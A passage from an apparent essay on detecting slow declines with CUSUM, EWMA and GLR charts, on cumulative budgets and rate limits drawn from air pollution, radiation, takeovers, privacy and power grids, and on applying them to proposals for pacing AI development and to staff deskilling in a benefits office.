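We can approximate the delay by ignoring chance variation. Until week 5, the underlying decline is no larger than the allowance, so the total does not grow. Over the next m weeks it grows by about 0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + m), or 0.025m(m + 1). This reaches h = 8 when m is about 17.4, which is in week 22. F. F. Gan's more exact calculation from 1992, reprinted in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, gives an average of 21.4 observations for the same k and h and a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per observation. The approximation is slightly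 too long because the total can rise by chance but can't fall below zero, so it tends to be above zero already when the decline exceeds the allowance.

A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length when nothing has changed:

(e^{2kb} − 2kb − 1)/(2k²), where b = h + 1.166

For k = 0.25 and h = 8, the average time between false alarms is about 740 weeks, the same as for the 3-point rule. The CUSUM therefore signals about ten weeks earlier without causing more false alarms. It is also more dependable, with a chance of about 95% or higher that it signals by week 30 and a chance of less than one in 10,000 that it still has not signalled by week 40.

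Raising h lengthens the delay less than one might expect, because the decline adds more to the total every week.

| h | Average time between false alarms | Approximate delay during the decline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 8 | 740 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 12 | 5,700 weeks | 26 weeks |

Raising h from 8 to 12 would delay a signal by about four weeks and almost eliminate false alarms. That is probably worthwhile for an office whose staff tend to start ignoring alarms after a few false ones.

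The CUSUM's one serious weakness is that it also adds up any error in the baseline. Suppose the true rate before the decline was 11.8%, but the office froze the baseline at 12% because it had only 25 weeks of data. Siegmund's formula then gives an average of about 117 weeks between false alarms instead of 740. The same error would shorten the 3-point rule's average only from 740 weeks to about 390. Before choosing a small k, the office should check that k is well above the likely error in its baseline.

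### What CUSUM's optimality covers

Textbooks often call the CUSUM optimal, which is true in a precise sense. E. S. Page, who introduced it, wanted an easy-to-use method and had no proof that it was optimal. Gary Lorden later showed that it becomes optimal as false alarms become very rare, and George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal, as Veeravalli and Banerjee recount.

According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022), the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay among all detectors whose average run length is at least some required value. The worst case combines the least favourable starting time for the change with the least favourable data before it. The proof assumes that observations are independent, that their distribution changes suddenly and then stays the same, and that the user already knows the distributions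 before and after the change.

To get this optimal detector, the user sets k to half the expected shift, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*. A k of 0.25 is therefore best for a sudden fall of half a standard deviation. If the office's override rate suddenly dropped by half a point and stayed there, the CUSUM would signal after about 29 weeks on average and the 3-point rule after about 161. But if the rate suddenly dropped from 12% to 8%, the 3-point rule would usually signal in the first week, while the CUSUM would take two or three. Some factories have run both charts together for this reason, and the office could too if it accepted somewhat more false alarms.

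The theorem doesn't cover a slow decline. The office's rate falls a little further every week, so there is no single shift for k to match. The CUSUM may still be a good choice, but the evidence for that has to come from calculations and simulations of drifting data.

### Weighted averages, and published comparisons

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives each week less weight than the one after it:

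E_t = (1 − λ)E_{t−1} + λx_t, starting from E₀ = μ₀

The detector signals a decline when E_t < μ₀ − Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where the square root appears because averaging reduces chance variation. An adaptive baseline uses the same average, but here the average smooths the current figure, and the office compares the result with the frozen 12%.

Srivastava and Wu found in *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* that the EWMA is less efficient than the CUSUM for a sudden change when false alarms are rare. For a slow drift, the two are nearly equal. Knoth reprints results for both detectors that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009, and the EWMA figures are in Knoth's *xDewma.arl*. Every version in the table below has an average run length of about 1,730 observations when the process is steady.

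| Drift per observation, in standard deviations | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 470 | 317 | 440 |
| 0.005 | 86.6 | 112 | 83.6 | 106 |
| 0.05 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The choice hardly matters for a drift of 0.05, the speed at the benefits office, so the manager may as well pick the detector that the staff find easiest to understand. A small k or λ is clearly better for slower drifts, because it lets the detector use a longer history, and a larger value is better for fast ones.

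The settings matter more when λ is so large that the EWMA resembles the single-week rule. Gan's 1991 figures, which Knoth also gives, are for charts that detect changes in both directions and have an average run length of 500. At a drift of 0.05, the delay is about 22 observations with λ = 0.047 or 0.242, but 27.5 with λ = 0.676. At a drift of 0.001, it ranges from 185 with the smallest λ to 289 with the largest.

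The table also shows that with a CUSUM and a frozen baseline, a slower decline takes longer to detect, but the total fall is smaller when the detector signals. The CUSUM with k = 0.25 signals after a fall of about 1.1 standard deviations at a drift of 0.05, and after about 0.4 at a drift of 0.005.

### When nobody knows how fast the change will be

The CUSUM's k and the EWMA's λ must be chosen in advance. A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) detector instead tries every possible starting week and speed of change, and measures how much better the best combination explains the data than no change does.

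For a slope, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, give a convenient form. Take a possible starting week s, and let i count the weeks since then. For a decline, the best estimate of the speed is

ĉ = Σ i(μ₀ − x_{s+i}) / Σ i²

and the strength of the evidence is

U_s = Σ i(μ₀ − x_{s+i}) / (σ√Σ i²)

The detector signals when the largest value of U_s²/2 over all starting weeks exceeds a threshold. To detect only declines, it excludes negative values of U_s. Later weeks get more weight because a real decline would show most clearly in them.

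A Virginia Tech dissertation, *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, found that the user of a GLR chart has to set only the threshold, and that when the chart signals, it also estimates when the drift began and how fast it is. If the benefits office knew that the decline had begun in week 0, by week 25 it could estimate the speed at about 0.05 points a week, with a standard error of 0.013. Having to estimate the starting week as well would make the speed estimate less certain, but it would still be much more useful to a manager than an alarm alone.

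The dissertation found that, when the change was a steady drift, a GLR chart designed for drift generally signalled sooner than one designed for a sudden shift, and located the start more accurately. Real declines may level off, however. In *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) studied changes that eventually settle at a new value. They proved that, when false alarms are rare, a GLR detector beats the CUSUM unless the final value matches one that the other charts were designed for.

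The GLR detector needs more computing than the CUSUM because it must reconsider every possible starting week each time. This is a problem for a factory sensor that takes thousands of readings a second, but not for an office with 52 figures a year. A common remedy is to consider only starting points within a recent window. The window must be longer than the expected delay, or the detector will be slow to detect the gradual changes it is meant to find.

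Cao and colleagues advise against monitoring the change from one week to the next, which would simplify the problem by turning a slope into a constant shift. In the benefits office, the average weekly change would be only 0.05 points, while the standard deviation would rise from 1 point to 1.4, because each difference contains the chance variation of two weeks. When Cao and colleagues tried this method on data from a simulated aircraft engine, a clear trend almost disappeared.

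### How the delay depends on the speed

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the theory to changes that continue to grow after they begin. They measure how much evidence of a change the data provide, on average, after n observations. For a sudden shift, this grows in proportion to n. For a steady drift of c per observation, it is

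g(n) = Σ (ci)²/(2σ²) ≈ c²n³/(6σ²)

If A is the required average run length, no detector can on average signal much before g(n) reaches ln A, provided that false alarms are very rare. Solving for n gives a delay of about

(6σ² ln A/c²)^{1/3}

With A = 740, the formula gives a delay of about 25 weeks for the benefits office. The CUSUM's 21 weeks is shorter, but this is consistent with the theorem because the formula becomes accurate only as A grows very large. At ordinary false-alarm rates, the formula is better for showing how the delay changes with speed than for estimating the delay itself.

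According to the formula, halving the speed of a decline lengthens the detection delay by about 59%. Zou, Liu and Wang found a similar increase of 60% for a CUSUM with k = 0.5, where halving the drift from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the delay from 61.8 observations to 98.6. A decline eight times slower takes about four times as long to detect, so the quantity has fallen about half as far by then.

Liang and colleagues also show that a detector with a long enough window can achieve the shortest possible delay in this limit, even if it must estimate the speed. Their theory also covers faster growth, such as the start of a new wave in a pandemic. It does not hold if the change fades quickly after it begins, because the evidence may build up too slowly for any detector to do well.

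### When one week resembles the last

These calculations assume that the chance variation in one week is independent of the variation in the next. In a real office, a difficult batch of claims might take several weeks to clear, or an unusually strict officer might be on leave for a month. Low figures would then come in clusters, which can trigger a CUSUM alarm even when there is no underlying decline.

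Let φ be the correlation between successive weeks. If it weakens in the usual way, to φ² after two weeks and φ³ after three, the variance of a long average is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be if the weeks were independent. For φ = 0.3 the factor is about 1.9. With this factor included, Siegmund's approximation implies that the office would have a false alarm roughly every 130 weeks instead of every 740.

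The manager could compensate for the correlation by raising h from 8 to about 13.5. This would restore the original rate of false alarms, but the approximate delay would grow from 22 weeks to 28. If the office were working to week 34, for example, to keep some weeks in reserve before the deadline, the time left after the signal would fall by half, from about 12 weeks to six.

A more careful method is to model the correlation and measure how surprising each figure is given the previous ones. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of Tze Leung Lai, who extended the optimality results to dependent data when false alarms are rare. His results require the evidence to build up at a stable long-run rate and assume the user has modelled the dependence correctly.

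The office should estimate φ from a period when the rate was steady. During a slow decline, neighbouring weeks resemble each other because early figures are high and later ones are low. An analyst who estimated φ from those weeks could mistake part of the trend for correlation, raise h and make the decline harder to detect.

### Watching several indicators

If an organisation watches 20 independent indicators and each gives a false alarm every 740 weeks, it will get a false alarm about every 37 weeks. To get back to one every 740 weeks overall, it would have to raise h from 8 to about 14 for each CUSUM. For a decline like the one in the benefits office, the approximate delay would again grow from 22 weeks to 28.

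Combining the evidence can recover some of this time. Cao and colleagues assume that each data stream has a probability p₀ of being affected, and add up

ln(1 − p₀ + p₀e^{U²/2})

over all the streams, where U is the strength of the evidence in each. A small p₀ largely ignores weak signals, so that dozens of unaffected indicators do not drown out a few that are changing. The streams may change at different speeds, and some may rise while others fall, as happened with the 21 sensors on the simulated aircraft engine.

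At a fixed threshold, combining four independent indicators that all drift at the same speed relative to their noise would give a signal about 37% sooner than using one. The benefits office could combine its override rate with the time officers spend on each draft and the share of planted errors they catch. But chance events, such as a staff shortage, may affect all these measures at once. If the manager knows how strongly the measures are correlated, Cao and colleagues' method can remove the correlation before they are combined. A combined alarm doesn't show which indicator has changed, so the office should also chart each one separately.

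### Checking as often as one likes

Managers who use ordinary significance tests often repeat them as new data arrive. A test's 5% risk of a false positive applies only if it is run once. If an analyst repeats it after each of 50 equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 32%. The detectors above avoid this problem because their average run lengths allow for weekly checks, but those calculations depend on the data following a bell curve with a known σ.

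Newer methods keep their guarantee however often people check, and they assume less about the data. They work like a fair bet against the claim that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, nobody can expect to profit from the bet, so a large profit is evidence that something has.

Planted errors in the benefits office are a good example, because each one has only two possible results. If officers still catch at least 80% of them, the office can use the following rule, starting from M = 0:

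- after a missed error, replace M with 2(M + 1)
- after a caught error, replace M with 0.75(M + 1)

With a 20% chance of a miss, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so M rises by an average of 1 with each test, or less if the officers do better than 80%. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 2,960, the average time before a false alarm is at least 2,960 tests, or 740 weeks at four tests a week. Liang and colleagues use the same argument to limit false alarms in their own detector.

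If the officers suddenly began to miss 40% of errors, the alarm would sound after roughly 76 tests, or 19 weeks. A gradual decline would take longer to detect, probably until after week 40. The override rate is the better early warning because four tests a week provide much less information than hundreds of ordinary decisions.

Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang set out the theory of such bets in their 2025 book *Hypothesis Testing with E-Values*. The same year, Drew Prinster and colleagues applied a related method to AI systems in use. Their monitor, WATCH, adapts to mild changes in the cases a system receives and raises an alarm when the relationship between the cases and the correct answers changes. This could prevent false alarms at the benefits office when its mix of claims shifts, but like any adaptive monitor, WATCH would need a frozen reference beside it.

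### Indicators that come once a year

National statistics often appear only once a year, so an analyst may have ten figures where the benefits office would have 500. In 1998 Elizabeth Weatherhead and colleagues published a widely used formula for how long it takes to detect a trend in environmental records. For annual figures, the number of years is about

n = (3.3 × √12 × σ/|trend| × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)))^{2/3}

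where σ is the standard deviation of the year-to-year variation, the trend is the change per year, and φ is the correlation between successive years. The formula follows from the uncertainty of a fitted line. With n independent figures, the standard error of its slope is about σ√12/n^{3/2}. An analyst who requires the slope to be at least two standard errors from zero, which corresponds to about 95% confidence, will have a 90% chance of detecting the trend if its true size is 3.3 standard errors.

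Suppose the share of officials who can do their work without AI varies by 1 percentage point from year to year and falls by 0.2 points a year. The formula gives about 15 years if successive years are independent, and about 21 if φ = 0.5.

| Trend per year, in standard deviations | Years needed, φ = 0 | Years needed, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |

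These waits are long compared with some forecasts of how fast people could lose influence to AI. If the process took five years, as in the faster of Benjamin Todd's estimates, an annual indicator would have to move by about one standard deviation every year for the trend to be detected in time, or nearly 1.8 if φ = 0.5. So if a national indicator looks flat after five years, that is weak evidence that nothing is happening, unless the indicator is precise enough to have shown a trend of the size people are worried about.

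More frequent measurement helps only if each new figure adds information. Independent monthly figures, each as precise as the annual ones, would cut the wait from 15 years to about six and a half. But if successive months had a correlation of 0.8, the wait would still be more than 13 years. Money is often better spent on larger surveys. Halving σ shortens the wait by 37%, although larger surveys reduce only sampling error, not real fluctuations in the economy.

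If a statistics office changes the definition of an indicator halfway through the period and nobody knows how the old and new versions compare, analysts have to estimate the slope within each half separately. This lengthens the wait to detect a trend from 15 years to almost 24, which is a strong reason to run both versions side by side for a while.

An established baseline shortens the wait. Weatherhead and colleagues' formula assumes that the starting level and the slope must both be estimated from the same data. If a long, stable record has already fixed the starting level and the analyst knows when the change began, √12 in the formula becomes √3, and the wait falls from 15 years to about nine. Many of the indicators closest to human influence have no such record yet, and the earlier level becomes harder to establish with each year that AI takes over more work.

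## Limiting total change and the speed of change

A change detector can show the manager of the benefits office that the override rate is probably falling, but not how far or how fast it should be allowed to fall. The office can decide this in advance by setting a cumulative budget, which limits the total change since a fixed starting point, and a rate limit, which limits the change within a given period.

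| Limit | Compares the present value with | Response to a slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Level threshold | A level that people consider dangerous | Trips at that level, perhaps too late |
| Cumulative budget | The value at a fixed starting date | Trips when the total change is large enough |
| Rate limit | The value one period ago | Never trips if the decline is slow enough |

For a single quantity, a budget can work like a threshold. A budget of 2 points from a baseline of 12% runs out at 10%, where a threshold of 10% would also trip. But nobody in the benefits office knows which level is dangerous, and they would need to know that to choose a threshold. They can still choose a budget, because that requires only knowing where they started and how much change they will accept before they investigate.

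### Clean air: a budget above a baseline

US national standards set one limit on air pollution for the whole country. On their own, they would let a region with very clean air become as polluted as the standard allows, so the Clean Air Act also limits how far pollution may rise above a baseline. Regulators call the permitted rise an increment.

For nitrogen dioxide, the annual standard is about 100 micrograms per cubic metre and the increment in most clean areas is 25. A concentration that starts at 20 may therefore rise to 45, but one that starts at 85 may rise only to 100, because the standard still applies. In large national parks and wilderness areas, the increment is 2.5.

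A company that wants to build a large power plant must show that its emissions, together with other increases since the baseline, will stay within the increment. It therefore can't get approval just by showing that its own plant adds very little. The increment doesn't renew each year, though existing plants can free some of it by cutting their emissions.

One weakness of the system is that an area's baseline generally dates from the first application for such a permit, so pollution that smaller sources added before then counts as part of the baseline. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it set its baseline in week 40. Another weakness of the system is that early applicants can use up the increment and leave nothing for a more valuable project later.

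### Radiation: a long limit and a short one

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, recommends two limits on workers' radiation doses. A worker may receive an average of up to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over five years, or 100 mSv in total, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. Averaging allows for an unusually busy year, while the single-year limit prevents anyone from receiving all 100 mSv in one year.

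The result depends on how an employer counts the five years. ICRP refers to defined five-year periods. If one period ended in 2025 and another began in 2026, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each year from 2024 to 2027, or 200 mSv in four years, without exceeding either limit. The EU's 2013 directive prevents this by requiring the average to hold over *any* five consecutive years where it permits a dose above 20 mSv in one year.

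Even then, a worker could receive 20 mSv every year for 50 years, or 1,000 mSv in total. Until the 1990s, US rules included an explicit lifetime budget. A worker aged N could accumulate 5(N − 18) rem, where 1 rem is 10 mSv, and receive up to 3 rem in a quarter. Someone who started this work at 40 had 110 rem available, and the budget grew by 5 rem a year, so they could take 12 rem a year for about 15 years before running out. An unused budget can therefore permit a long period of rapid change unless the rate limit is also strict.

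### Takeovers: a limit on speed alone

Australian law normally requires a shareholder who wants more than 20% of a company's votes to make a takeover offer, which gives other shareholders a chance to sell. Under the Corporations Act's exception for creeping purchases, someone who has held at least 19% throughout the past six months may buy more, as long as the new holding is no more than 3 percentage points above what it was six months earlier.

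At that pace, a shareholder can go from 20% to more than half the votes in about five years. The exception slows a gradual takeover but doesn't prevent it, because the reference point moves up with each purchase. This may be acceptable for a company, since large shareholders must disclose changes of 1 percentage point or more and the other shareholders have years to respond. It would be much less useful against a change that nobody had to disclose.

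### Privacy: when a budget renews

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose information is in a database. Software adds random noise to each answer it gives, so that the answer reveals little about any one person. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures the possible privacy loss. Including or leaving out one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

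With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. But the losses add up, so after 50 such answers the total ε could be 5 and the factor as high as 148. The database owner can set a total budget and stop answering questions when it runs out. More careful accounting shows that the loss from many small queries still grows, though more slowly than this simple sum.

In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software that Apple used to collect data from Mac users. Each item of data had an ε of 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses of the data. This budget renewed daily, so the permitted total reached 480 after 30 days. Even one day's budget allows a person's data to change the probability of a given output by a factor of almost nine million, so the formal guarantee was weak from the start and soon meant practically nothing. Apple disputed the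 findings, and the totals assume the worst case, in which somebody can link all of one person's data.

A budget B that renews after every period T permits change at a speed of B/T indefinitely, so it limits the speed of change but not the total. This is enough if whatever the budget protects recovers equally fast. A fishery can have a new quota every year because fish breed, but leaked personal information doesn't become private again when a privacy budget renews.

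### The power grid: when a rate limit trips needlessly

Many small generators in Britain have relays that disconnect them if the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz), changes too quickly. A rapid change can mean a fault has cut the generator and its neighbourhood off from the rest of the grid. If the generator kept running, it could endanger engineers working on lines they believed were dead. In 2019 many of these relays tripped at 0.125 Hz per second.

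On 9 August that year, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Within about a second, the grid lost 1,131 megawatts (MW) from an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and some small generators. The frequency then fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second, and the relays disconnected roughly another 350 MW, according to the system operator's report. Those generators had still been connected to the main grid, which needed their power. After another part of the gas station failed, the frequency dropped to 48.8 Hz and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers.

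The setting had become more sensitive as the grid changed. After a sudden loss of power P, the frequency at first falls at a speed of about

50P/(2E)

where E is the energy stored in the grid's heavy spinning machines. If E is 200 gigawatt-seconds, a loss of 1,000 MW produces a fall of 0.125 Hz per second. If wind and solar power replace half of those machines, a loss of 500 MW is enough. Under a national programme, the relays' owners have since moved to a setting of 1 Hz per second, which must last for half a second. This makes needless disconnections much less likely, although the relays may also take longer to detect a real separation.

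### A budget and a rate limit for the benefits office

Suppose the manager allows a total fall of 2 percentage points from the frozen baseline of 12%. The underlying rate reaches this limit in week 40, which is the last moment to start the officers' training. But the manager can't see the underlying rate and has to rely on averages, which lag behind it.

| End of week | Total fall shown by quarterly averages | Fall since the previous quarter |
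|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |
| 26 | 1.00 points | 0.65 points |
| 39 | 1.65 points | 0.65 points |
| 52 | 2.30 points | 0.65 points |

The manager would therefore think in week 39 that some of the budget was left and learn only in week 52 that it had run out. If the office set a smaller budget of 1.5 points and recalculated a 13-week average every week, the budget would typically run out by about week 36, leaving four weeks to start the training.

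Now suppose the budget is 1 point and renews each quarter. The decline uses 0.65 points a quarter, so on the trend alone the budget never runs out, even though the rate has fallen by 4 points by week 80. Chance variation would push the measured fall above 1 point in about one quarter in five, but the budget would reset the next quarter.

The manager could choose a stricter rate limit, but chance variation would then cause more false alarms. A 13-week average has a standard error of 0.28 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.39 points, so a quarterly fall of 0.65 points is only about 1.7 standard errors. A limit of 0.65 points would catch the decline in about half of all quarters, and in a steady office it would give a false alarm about once in five years.

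Longer averages make the evidence clearer. If the manager compares two successive averages of n weeks each, the decline between them is 0.05n points and the standard error is √(2/n). The decline reaches three standard errors when n is about 19, so the comparison needs almost 39 weeks of data. The budget provides nearly as much evidence by week 26, when the total fall of 1 point is 2.9 standard errors, even allowing for error in the baseline. The budget needs less time because the decline has not affected its baseline.

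A rate limit is more useful for faster declines. If the override rate fell by more than 0.1 points a week, or 1.3 a quarter, it would become unsafe before the 40 weeks of training could finish, even if training began on the first day. A quarterly fall of 1.3 points is 3.3 standard errors, so the manager would probably notice it within a quarter or two. The office would then need a quicker remedy than training, such as borrowing experienced officers.

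The budget should refill only when the officers' skills recover, not because a new financial year has started. After the training, the manager could restore the budget if officers again caught about 80% of planted errors.

### Speed limits in the proposals for AI

Several recent proposals would limit how fast AI develops. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways of "pacing the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide.

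The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address this directly, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or instead to limit what goes into developing the models. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

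The bill's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but they are threshold safeguards. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and a slow hazard may never look immediate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also proposes a speed limit as one of five principles for legislation. A company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. The limit is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

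Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day waiting period wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would reach a dangerous level of capability. Six waiting periods would then add at most 84 days.

The real delay could be shorter, since researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days would postpone it by about two weeks. These are medians from a model with very uncertain results. Lifland also estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Landymore (2026) reports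 in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is delaying by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

A company could avoid the waiting period by making a series of slightly better models, because the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that every small improvement would count. The rule could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small improvements added up.

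### Measuring the speed of AI progress

Enforcing a speed limit requires a measure of speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Such a limit would loosen with evidence of progress in safety, which is better than renewing it on a fixed schedule.

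Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit of 0.05 on the total fall would have taken more than two years to reach at the earlier speed but less than four months at the later one. A regulator who set such a limit would therefore also have to monitor the speed to know how soon the next decision would be due.

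Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A company that had reached the limit on loss could put more effort into that stage instead.

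Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be worthwhile, but they prefer other methods.

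One alternative is to limit computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log how they use their chips and disclose the totals. In their example, research on making AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They argue that thorough auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. But a percentage limit would allow more research as a company bought more chips. If its computing power grew 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one.

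Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is already a speed trigger. It applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The fixed baseline is a strength, because if the company compared each year with the last, progress could speed up by 90% every year without reaching the threshold.

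Even so, nobody can be sure whether Anthropic has crossed it. The company said in November 2026 that it might do so imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. That uncertainty is too large compared with the limit, as it is for the benefits office manager assessing a quarterly fall of 0.65 points.

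Like capability thresholds, all these limits apply to AI and don't account for what people can still do. OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people could, in principle, do so, because the gap would widen if people lost skills, even if AI didn't improve. Landymore reports that Altman said the limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures. But somebody would have to measure what people can do, and confidence can also grow just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

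The SAFE AI Act comes closer to limiting delegation itself, because it would let CAISI require AI companies to maintain set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But the Act would not protect human influence in the offices and ministries that use the finished models.

### A budget for delegated decisions

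A government could try to limit how many decisions an organisation hands over to AI, but it would first have to define what counts as one decision. An office could count a claim as one decision or split it into five, and correcting an address matters much less than refusing a disability benefit. Delegated decisions have no common unit like the millisievert, which radiation safety uses to put different exposures on one scale, and any weights for their importance would be controversial.

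It would probably be easier to limit the loss of people's ability to take decisions back from AI. In the benefits office, where delegation is already complete, the limit could apply to the drop in planted errors that staff catch or the increase in the time they need to work without AI.

An organisation that saves money by delegating should not set its budget alone. Apple chose the size of its own privacy budget and when it renewed, whereas power companies don't choose their own clean-air increments. A regulator for each sector could set the limits with advice from people who do the work. It could also count together all the offices that rely on the same pool of trained staff, much as the clean-air rules count all the sources in an area. Otherwise each office might stay within its own budget while assuming it could hire trained staff from the others.

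Such a limit would also block some useful automation. Suppose the benefits office had to decide 20% of its claims without AI drafts, and officers working alone got 6% of those wrong. Officers who are still in practice get 3% wrong when they use drafts, so the rule would raise the overall error rate from 3% to 3.6%.

| Situation in week 80 | Wrong decisions without the rule | Wrong decisions with the rule |
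|---|---|---|
| Drafts are unchanged, and the rule keeps officers in practice | 7% | 3.6% |
| Drafts have improved, and officers would have stayed in practice anyway | 2% | 2.8% |

The rule would nearly halve the number of wrong decisions in one case and increase it by 40% in the other. Regulators should therefore let an office relax the rule once tests with planted errors show that its staff have kept their skills.

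Some automation takes no work away from people. A clinic that has never had a specialist loses no expertise when it uses AI to read scans, and limiting delegation there could do harm. Regulators could exempt such uses, but that would give companies a reason to claim that work people already do is new. A limit is easiest to justify where people already do the work well, mistakes are serious, and replacement staff take a long time to train.

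## Scheduling reassessments that need no alarm

Detectors and budgets respond only to quantities that someone has chosen to measure. An alarm on the benefits office's override rate would not react if everyone who could train new officers retired. A periodic reassessment is a full review held on a fixed schedule, even if no alarm has sounded and each week's change has been small.

A review also lets people consider several changes together. Suppose the trainers have retired, and finding new ones would lengthen the officers' training from 40 weeks to 55. The training would then have to start by week 25 to finish before the harm in week 80. In week 25, neither the retirements nor an override rate of about 11% would look urgent alone, but given both, the office would have to act at once.

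### The ten-year review of nuclear plants

Nuclear plant operators check their equipment constantly and investigate serious events. In many countries they also conduct a periodic safety review about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a guide to these reviews in 2013 and has sent its member states a draft replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. According to the draft, routine and special reviews are generally not comprehensive enough on their own.

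The IAEA recommends ten years because a lot is likely to change in that time. Safety standards and scientific knowledge advance, equipment ages, experienced staff leave, and many small modifications may together have made the plant less safe. With a longer interval, operators might discover important problems too late and lose the knowledge of the people who did the previous review. These reasons support regular reviews, but they don't show that ten years is better than eight or twelve.

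Reviewers examine 14 "safety factors". Several concern the plant, including its design, actual condition and ageing. Others cover safety calculations, past performance, lessons from other plants, emergency planning, and the management and staff. The reviewers then assess how their findings affect one another. They judge the plant against current standards, so an operator can't defend an old plant by showing that it meets the rules in force when it was built.

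The benefits office could use a shorter list: the accuracy of the drafts, the officers' skill, the number of claims, the people available to train or hire, and how long the office would need to switch to working without AI.

Some countries, including the United States, rely on continuous oversight instead, which the IAEA accepts if it is equally thorough. This approach lets operators fix problems as they arise, but only once somebody has recognised them.

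### Cracks nobody was looking for

In August 2021, during the ten-yearly review of reactor 1 at Civaux, the French power company EDF used ultrasound to check the emergency cooling pipes for thermal fatigue, which is damage from changes in temperature. Inspectors got large, unexpected signals, according to France's nuclear safety institute (IRSN, 2023). These came from welds on all four lines of the system, although the 2011 inspection had found no defects (EDF, 2022). EDF cut out the affected sections, and its laboratory found stress corrosion, a kind of cracking that nobody had expected in those pipes.

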